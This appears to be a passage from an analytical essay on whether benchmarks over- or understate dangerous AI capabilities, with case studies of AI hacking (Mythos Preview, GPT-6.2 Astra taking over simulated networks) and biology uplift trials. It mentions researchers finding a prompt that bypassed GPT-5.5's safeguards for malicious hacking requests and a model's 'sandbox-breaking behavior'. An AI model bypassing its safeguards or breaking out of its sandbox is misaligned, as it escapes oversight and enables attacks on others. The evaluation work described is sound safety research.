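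Whether a score based on the best attempt is too high depends on the attack. Someone searching open-source code for flaws can run a model many times in private and check each result automatically, but someone breaking into a live network may get caught on the second try. Wallace and colleagues estimate that their model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the hardest contest set. A well-funded group might manage that offline, but it would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden. A failed biology experiment can take weeks and use up materials, so a score from the best of 12 answers would exaggerate the practical help even more in biology.

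Feedback can have a similar effect. In McFadyen's experiment, answering Humanity's Last Exam questions repeatedly raised the model's score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. A hacker often gets this feedback from the target, since an exploit either works or fails, but someone with a difficult factual question usually doesn't know which of five answers to believe. Even in the runs without feedback, the main scoring method gave credit for a correct answer that the model later abandoned. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

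Ordinary faults in a test can also inflate scores, even on dangerous-capability tests, which nobody uses for advertising. The shortcut in the memory-corruption problems added 21 points to GPT-4 Turbo's best result. According to METR's review, an earlier version of a test on laboratory procedures overestimated the models' abilities, and OpenAI had to run it again.

The blog Planned Obsolescence objects to high scores for a different reason. Tests of biological knowledge are much easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably safe, while one that passes may still be of little use to a terrorist. This is compatible with Gwern's remark that successes prove more than failures, because Gwern's remark is about the ability being tested and the blog's argument is about a harder one. A correct answer proves that the model can answer the question, but not that it can guide a novice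 through months of laboratory work. A wrong answer is good evidence against the harder ability only if that ability requires the easier one and the tester elicited the easier one well. In the blog's example, models did much worse than researchers at correcting laboratory procedures, but the researchers could use tools and the models couldn't.

### When the net error is downward

A test underestimates an ability when its elicitation gap is larger than its inflation. This is most likely when the model refuses to answer, lacks tools or must stop early, and an attacker could easily remove those limits. Hacking software offline is one example, because the attacker can check each result and try again without being noticed. A refused biology question is another, since the model may score zero however much it knows.

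A test can measure an untargeted ability about right, or too high, when a developer removes refusals, retrains the model, provides good tools and accepts the best of many attempts. The result is more likely to be too high if the real task allows few attempts and gives little feedback, as laboratory work often does.

The second step of the four-step argument is therefore too broad. Being untargeted doesn't by itself make an ability's score too low, and larger budgets revealed more hidden ability in mathematics than in medical advice. The invented example used an elicitation gap of 10 points for the dangerous ability, which is plausible for a test with a modest budget, far too small for a model that refuses, and probably too large for a test as thorough as OpenAI's hacking study.

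## What does AI hacking show about an ability that was not a training target?

OpenAI's worst-case study found little hidden hacking ability in its 2025 open-weight model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. Anthropic first gave access to selected firms and open-source projects, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their own software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for this skill, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to work for a long time without help). If they are right, Anthropic sharply improved a dangerous ability by working on related ones.

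### How much better Mythos Preview was

To break into a computer, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in some software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control or steal data. Anthropic's researchers wrote in March 2026 that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

Carlini and colleagues compared the two models in two tests. In one, the models tried to write exploits for Firefox bugs that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had already fixed in the next version. In the other, each model had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. The researchers graded the damage from 1, a simple crash, to 5, full control of the program.

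*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours.

Two public tests of exploit writing appeared a few weeks later. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of programs. Academic researchers led both projects, but Anthropic ran its own models on the tests, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

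| Test | Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox bugs | Working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs | Full takeovers of patched programs | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated company network | Completed attacks in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |
| ExploitBench | Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | Flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

The Firefox result needs the most caution. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times. *Firefox 147*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on the model, gives the combined rate of full and partial success as 84%, which implies about 250 attempts and a full success rate of roughly 72%. Without the two easiest bugs, the full success rate drops to 4.4%. Most of the 181 exploits therefore used those two bugs, and the ratio of 90 to 1 doesn't describe a typical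 bug. The combined rate is better evidence of a jump, because without those two bugs it is still 85.2% for Mythos Preview, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6.

In the test on open-source programs, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many low-level crashes as Opus 4.6, but it took over ten programs while Opus 4.6 took over none. In AISI's simulation it completed an average of 22 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. A moderate improvement at individual steps can produce a large jump in finished attacks. If a model gets through each of n steps with probability q, and can't continue after a failure, then

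chance of finishing = qⁿ

If an attack takes 32 steps, a model that succeeds at each step 91% of the time finishes 5% of its attacks. At 96% it finishes 27%, and at 98% it finishes 52%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry, so this is only a rough guide. But it shows how general gains in reliability, which developers do train for, could make a model suddenly useful for hacking without any training in hacking.

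Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even if the two models were equally good, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three successes went to Mythos Preview. But AISI's shorter exercises also suggest improvement. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, and no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

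The simulation may have understated the model's ability, because the model was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. But the conditions were easier than in a real attack, because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

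### Tests that were too easy to show the jump

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon seemed to have caught up with Mythos Preview. It finished the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts and beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), noted that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally capable at hacking, Anthropic's alarm looked exaggerated.

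The result was close partly because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, tested later, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 had by then completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, which the early version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

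The other reason is that several tests left almost no room for higher scores. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's standard set on every attempt, even with a token limit that AISI considers low. Carlini and colleagues found that the model mostly saturated their existing benchmarks, so they had it look for unknown flaws in real software instead. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced the model.

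Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including the newer and harder ones, into one scale. The best models had improved at a fairly steady rate since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). These intervals overlap, but Epoch AI has little doubt that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits.

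A test with a low ceiling understates ability, and better elicitation can't fix this because no tool or prompt can raise a score above 100%. Targeted abilities can be understated this way too. The problem is especially serious for dangerous abilities, because a developer that relied on the public tests could have missed the jump entirely. In this case, the harder tests arrived after Anthropic had decided to restrict the model.

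### Did it also get better at finding flaws?

Epoch AI is less sure about this half of the claim, partly because the public tests on which AI models can still improve mostly measure exploit writing. It looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 organizations recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

The rise could come from a better model or from more searching. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs searching the operating system OpenBSD, which found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. At that price, the credits would pay for about 5,000 such searches. A weaker model with that budget might also have found many flaws. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models recognize several of the flaws Anthropic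 showcased, though recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

Earlier models had already done much of the searching for flaws in curl, a tool for transferring data that has been installed more than twenty billion times. Its code is among the most thoroughly checked in the world. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's lead developer, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on the code and sent a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, curl's security team judged that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The fifth was a real flaw of low severity.

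Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more security flaws. The curl developer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools and called the hype about it "primarily marketing", but added that one project proves little about others.

The small number of findings could mean that the model was no better at finding flaws, or that few flaws remained. Some may well have remained, since security researchers sent curl new reports of suspected flaws while the developer was still drafting the post. But this was a single initial scan, and the developer had no chance to try other prompts. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview does not find serious flaws in all the software it scans, but weak evidence about how it compares with older models on less carefully checked software.

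XBOW, a security firm, made a more direct comparison by testing several models on the same tasks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models could also read the source code. XBOW's chart shows that Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for each one it missed, against roughly 7.5 for GPT-5.5, so they found about 92% and 88% of the flaws, a difference of only about four percentage points. Mythos Preview probably improved at finding flaws, but by much less than at exploiting them.

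### The view from March 2025

A year before Mythos Preview, the same kind of work had seemed to show that AI progress was mostly an illusion. In *On Recent AI Model Progress*, Valentine (2025) described founding ZeroPath, a start-up that uses language models to look for security flaws. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had noticeably improved the product in 2024. Almost none of the later models made a significant difference, either on the company's private tests or in finding new bugs, though their public benchmark scores kept rising. Other founders told Valentine similar stories about their own industries.

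The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. Valentine considered finding security flaws a good test of whether models were improving outside narrow programming tasks, because hardly any public benchmark covered the difficult parts, such as navigating a large codebase and working out what its security is supposed to guarantee. In early 2025, gains on targeted abilities seemed to have spread very little to this untargeted one.

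Valentine suspected that some companies trained on test answers, and that the tests were too much like exams to predict useful work. A Google DeepMind employee commented that the company didn't deliberately cheat but did tune its models to raise scores on notable benchmarks, probably with some overfitting. The employee thought benchmarks had mostly stopped predicting usefulness. Another commenter, who did similar security work, had also seen little benefit from OpenAI's reasoning models but wasn't sure whether the models lacked the ability or needed different prompts.

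One of Valentine's complaints was about behavior more than ability. The models kept reporting "potential" problems that no attacker could use, even when told not to, perhaps because chat training had taught them to sound clever. A model that can write a working exploit can check whether a flaw is real before reporting it, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. Better exploit writing may therefore have made the model more useful for finding flaws, even if it spotted only a few more of them.

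Valentine was probably right about the models available in March 2025, when the essay appeared. No model could complete AISI's expert tasks at the time. But it would have been a mistake to expect the lack of progress to continue. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow almost sevenfold in the 13 months between the essay and Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview exceeded that trend.

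ZeroPath still argues that the software around a model matters more than the model. In 2026 it wrote that its harness, using models six months old, had matched Mythos Preview's results on curl. ZeroPath sells that harness, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the claim is consistent with what curl's developer says about the earlier tools. If the claim is true, older models had a sizeable elicitation gap at finding flaws. In July 2026 ZeroPath also introduced a harder test, in which models must find and exploit unknown flaws in the internet's most important software, and reported that the models of the time scored zero.

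### The models since then

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 36.7% on the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, a modest gain over Mythos Preview's 29.2%. Mythos 5.2, released in November, found 89.6% of 1,829 flaws that others had already published, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

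Published flaws are an imperfect test because a model may have memorized them from its training data, as Carlini and colleagues noted in April. Mozilla's experience is more informative. Successive Claude models had already helped it remove many of the easier bugs from Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in finding new ones. A larger budget could explain part of the increase, and Mozilla works closely with Anthropic. Still, the increase is harder to dismiss than the rise in recorded flaws after Project Glasswing, because Mozilla compared two recent models on the same browser.

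The largest recent change came from OpenAI's models. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a simulated company network with stronger security than the 32-step one. The designers had not planted any way in, whereas every program in Project Naptime had a known flaw. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

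The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 74%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. But nobody was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that the model could do the same to a company with an alert security team.

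AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, which matters less for an attacker who can get around them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that earlier in the year, AISI's researchers needed six hours to find a prompt that bypassed GPT-5.5's public safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

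AISI built the new simulated network to replace tests that had become too easy for models. It expected the simulation to remain difficult "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Within the same year, two models could beat it every time.

### Was hacking really untargeted?

Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview covers only explicit training, and outsiders can't check it without seeing the training data. A model that learns ordinary programming tasks, such as reading unfamiliar code, running it, finding out why it fails and fixing it, has practised much of what an exploit writer does. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that the improvements that help the model repair flaws also help it exploit them.

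Hacking has also improved at about the same pace as programming. AISI's doubling time for hacking tasks is 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months that METR's results imply for software tasks. Spillover from programming would produce this match, but the general factor in benchmark scores means that many pairs of abilities improve together anyway.

Mythos Preview fits this explanation a little less well. It was far above AISI's trend for hacking, but including it in METR's software data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. One model can't change a trend very much, and METR tested the weaker early version, according to a LessWrong discussion, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* The extra jump in hacking might come from slightly greater reliability at each step in a long chain, or from security practice that Anthropic doesn't count as explicit training.

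Companies had been measuring hacking long before April 2026. Epoch AI's review used Cybench scores and the hacking contest results that OpenAI had published in its safety reports since o3 or earlier. Google and Meta reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, respectively, scored zero on Irregular's test, presumably as evidence of safety. But Anthropic regularly ran its five-level crash test on its own models. If a developer keeps whichever version of a model does best on such a test, it has targeted hacking, even if it never trained the model to hack.

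Some models now come with a security label, which can be misleading. Anthropic presents Mythos as its model for security work, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5, with some safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states the same about the November versions. The Mythos name therefore describes what the model will do and who may use it, and isn't evidence of extra training. OpenAI also has a security version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which appears in Epoch AI's data.

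The market for these skills is also growing. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a service that uses Mythos 5.2 to scan customers' code for flaws. A company that earns money from finding flaws has a reason to train its models to find them, and also to write exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Even if hacking was not a training target for Mythos Preview, that is hard to argue for models released in late 2026.

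### What follows for other abilities

If Anthropic's account is accurate, Mythos Preview is the strongest known example of transfer from a targeted ability to a dangerous one. GPT-5.5 reached a similar level on several tests within weeks, which suggests the gain didn't depend on one company's methods. But two companies that both privately trained for hacking would have produced the same result. The exploits work either way, but if Anthropic did train for hacking, the case loses most of its value as evidence of transfer.

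Hacking is a favorable case for skills transferring from programming, because it is closely related and gives quick feedback. A model's progress in programming is a much weaker reason to expect progress in persuasion or laboratory biology.

The hacking case only partly supports the claim that tests miss untargeted abilities because testers elicit them poorly. Opus 4.6 scored close to zero at writing exploits, and Mythos Preview did far better when Anthropic repeated the Firefox experiment, so most of that change was probably a real gain in ability. Poor elicitation better explains the results for finding flaws, where older models with good harnesses may have come close to Mythos Preview. For exploit writing, the main problem was that the public tests were too easy. Even perfect elicitation on Cybench would not have shown how much the model had improved.

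## Why have high biology scores brought less practical help than expected?

A model can carry out a whole cyberattack from a computer, but in biology somebody still has to do the laboratory work. By spring 2025, a leading model outscored most expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. That summer, researchers gave models of the same generation to beginners in a real laboratory. They completed the main series of tasks no more often than beginners who had only the internet. Developers have little reason to inflate their scores on tests of dangerous biology, so inflation probably doesn't explain the gap. The gap is a problem for the four-step argument because it suggests that a dangerous ability can also be much weaker in practice than on tests.

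### The written test and the experts' forecasts

Jasper Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It covers practical problems in virology experiments, and virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and excludes explicitly hazardous material.

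Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the model must identify every correct one, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time at most. Experts averaged 22.2%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

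The result shows that o3 was better than most experts at answering this kind of question without help. The low expert average doesn't mean that virologists usually fail at their work, because a virologist whose experiment goes wrong can ask a colleague or run another experiment, which the test doesn't allow.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about AI abilities that included matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts thought these abilities would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then found that o3 could already match such a team on the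 test.

The median expert in the survey also put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, including this one. That increase depends on the experts' assumption that a model with such a score would give people real help.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

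The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core set, which imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

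Four of the 77 people with models completed the core set (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The usual way to compare two such rates is

risk ratio = success rate with models / success rate without models

The trial estimated that using models made success 0.79 times as likely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could not rule out that models make success two and a half times as likely.

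The secondary results suggest that the models may have helped modestly. The model group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The largest effect was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

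These P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several tasks, so the cell result is suggestive at best.

The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked, all except the final step of the DNA task. An analysis planned after the fact pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. There was about an 86% probability that the effect was positive.

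Forecasters had expected much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected predictions from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would complete the core set without models and 27% with them. Virologists made the largest errors, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters the smallest, with 8% and 16%.

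Of the 65 respondents who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most respondents evidently didn't think the danger depended mainly on beginners using models from summer 2025.

### Novices with the same generation of models at a computer

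Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer. The models were again from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but this time access to them made a large difference. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5.

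| Task | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions on human pathogens (Zhang) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Growing human cells (Hong) | 55.3% | 68.8% | – |
| Core laboratory set (Hong) | 6.6% | 5.2% | – |

The comparison with experts favors the novices, who could spend 90 minutes on a question while the experts had at most 30. Without models, the novices also scored about as well as guessing on the virology test, so almost any useful information would have multiplied their score. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written questions. Even so, a rise from 5% to 28% is much larger than any in the laboratory trial.

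Zhang's team found no benefit from using models on one of the longest problems, a virology design exercise that took up to 13 hours. People without models averaged 58.2% and people with them 53.4%, not a significant difference. Both groups had received the main research paper on the subject, so the models may have had less to add. Some models also refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. If the paper was the reason, models were most useful for finding information that the novices lacked, some of which a real attacker might find by other means.

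Earlier trials were mostly too small to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials. One, with eight people, found no evidence of uplift, and the other, with ten, found a trend in favor of AI. It also lists a planning exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold. So in several studies, models have helped more with written work than with laboratory work. Nobody seems to have repeated the large laboratory trial with 2026 models and published the results.

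### Why the laboratory result was so much weaker

Part of the explanation may be that the trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the very large one that many forecasters expected is unlikely. The trial's low power leaves it uncertain how much help is lost in practice, but is not itself a loss or an elicitation gap.

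Another explanation is that written tests leave out manual skill. A model can describe healthy cells correctly, but a beginner may still be unable to recognize them under a microscope. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if watching a procedure teaches more than reading about it. This is a clear case of loss in practice, since better prompts would not improve anyone's manual skill.

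But manual skill seems to explain less than people first thought. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and the research organization RAND. The researchers read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

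The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) made the right DNA, so most of the failures appeared to happen during the lab work. But many people had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used a wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

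If the other 31 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have made the right DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But it shows that bad choices on a computer could have mattered as much as poor laboratory technique, at least in this task. The models often gave wrong advice at this step, though they had beaten experts on the virology questions.

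Some of this wrong advice reflects a real lack of ability that the virology test didn't measure, since answering a question about a failed experiment and comparing long DNA sequences are different skills. The rest may have come from how people asked. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse with poor prompts than newer models do. Hong and colleagues note that a novice may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas the benchmark questions are written in precise technical language.

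Zhang's results support this. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, but novices who could use several models scored only 25.3%, so they had access to better answers than the ones they submitted.

Whether this counts as loss in practice or an elicitation gap depends on the purpose of the trial. For a novice with four hours of training and eight weeks to work, it is loss in practice, because such a novice would really have difficulty using the model. For a determined attacker who has months to learn, it is an elicitation gap, and the trial's result is too low. METR adds that other people might spend months building tools that make a model easier to use, and considers it unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

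More effort with the models might not have helped. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of the cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But neither heavier use nor more uploads predicted success at growing cells. This is weak evidence either way, because people who were struggling may have used the models more.

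A newer test suggests that the problem isn't confined to novices. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading models the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked each model to decide on the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the grading criteria. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

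An expert might supply that hint without noticing, but a novice couldn't. The absolute scores mean less, because the researchers reworked tasks that a model passed too easily, which is close to the practice Bowman objected to. They also ran each model only once per task.

The last explanation is that better models have replaced those of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. This is a real gain in ability, so the 2025 trial wasn't wrong about the models it tested, but it is a poor guide to how much help a beginner could get today. Parry's forecasters, most of whom answered before the reanalysis appeared, expected only 7% of people with models to complete the core set if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If these forecasters resembled the experts in the earlier survey, they had also overestimated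 by years how long models would take to match virologists on written tests.

The evidence points to substantial loss in practice for novices in 2025, partly because they lacked manual skill and partly because they communicated poorly with the models. Subtracting the 5% in the laboratory from a model's score on the virology test would not measure that loss, because the laboratory figure measures people completing tasks and the test score measures a model answering questions. But biology looks less like the top row of the invented table than the bottom row, where nearly all of the shortfall is loss in practice.

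General practice with exam questions could inflate a model's virology score a little, but that would not explain the gap between written and laboratory results, because the novices who used models also did well on the written questions and poorly in the laboratory.

### How developers judge their newest models

Companies cannot wait for a laboratory trial before every release. They often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, according to METR's review of the trial. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, during which four leading models came out. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some large biology benchmarks, and METR thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. It proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests. Low scores on those tests used to be reassuring, but models now beat the experts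 on most of them.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its lower biology threshold, which concerns chemical or biological weapons that are not novel. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons of these kinds.

Written tests may give little warning of a sudden jump in ability. In AISI's simulated network attack, a moderate improvement at individual steps produced a large increase in finished attacks. Laboratory projects also consist of long chains of steps, and in 2025 the model group was already slightly ahead at nearly every step without finishing more often. If a later model removes the main bottleneck, completion rates could rise quickly while scores on written questions, which are already above the experts', barely change. A trial like Hong's would detect this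 better, but only after people had used the model for months.

OpenAI has started to use tests that are closer to research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three. In the first, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 results that academics had not yet published. Nobody could have trained on those results, but 21 are too few to detect a small improvement. In the second, the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. These tests are more informative about planning than the virology questions, but a simulation still doesn't include a person doing the laboratory work.

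The need for manual skill may also protect less against misuse than the trial suggests. Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is not a reliable safeguard. In the trial, more than half of the novices without models learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, which fits this argument. But few completed the whole core set of tasks, and the organizers had simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to arrange.

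### Is biology still an untargeted ability?

Ordinary laboratory biology is now a commercial target. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) advertises a specialized life-science research model that can help with real laboratory work, among other uses. Eligible organizations worldwide have been able to apply for access since September 2026. In November, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data (*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*). The company criticizes existing benchmarks for using charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

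OpenAI is thus working on some of the skills that the written tests of 2025 left out. If it succeeds, models will become more useful to drug developers, and some of that help would also be useful to attackers. This work also gives OpenAI a reason to advertise high scores on laboratory tasks, so future biology scores may be more inflated than those of 2025.

Developers are trying to keep the dangerous part of biology out of reach at the same time. The public Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards, and Anthropic lets verified life-science organizations apply for its twin, Claude Mythos 5.2. Such safeguards limit who gets an answer without reducing what the model knows. They may not have limited much in 2025, since 89.6% of the people with models in Zhang's study gave no sign of having trouble getting past them. (That is weaker than saying they found it easy.)

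Researchers are also experimenting with removing hazardous knowledge from models. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) mentions filtering hazardous documents out of the training data and trying to make a finished model unlearn what they contained. If either approach works, a low score on hazardous questions is accurate, unless an attacker can easily restore the knowledge by retraining the model or giving it the missing documents.

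The Virology Capabilities Test would be a poor way to check whether developers had removed hazardous knowledge from a model, because it excludes explicitly hazardous material. A model could lose the knowledge they wanted to remove and still outscore the virologists. General laboratory skill is becoming a targeted ability while developers try to suppress the most hazardous knowledge, and a single biology score can't show how far each effort has succeeded.

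## Do disappointing results in ordinary work show that dangerous capabilities are overrated?

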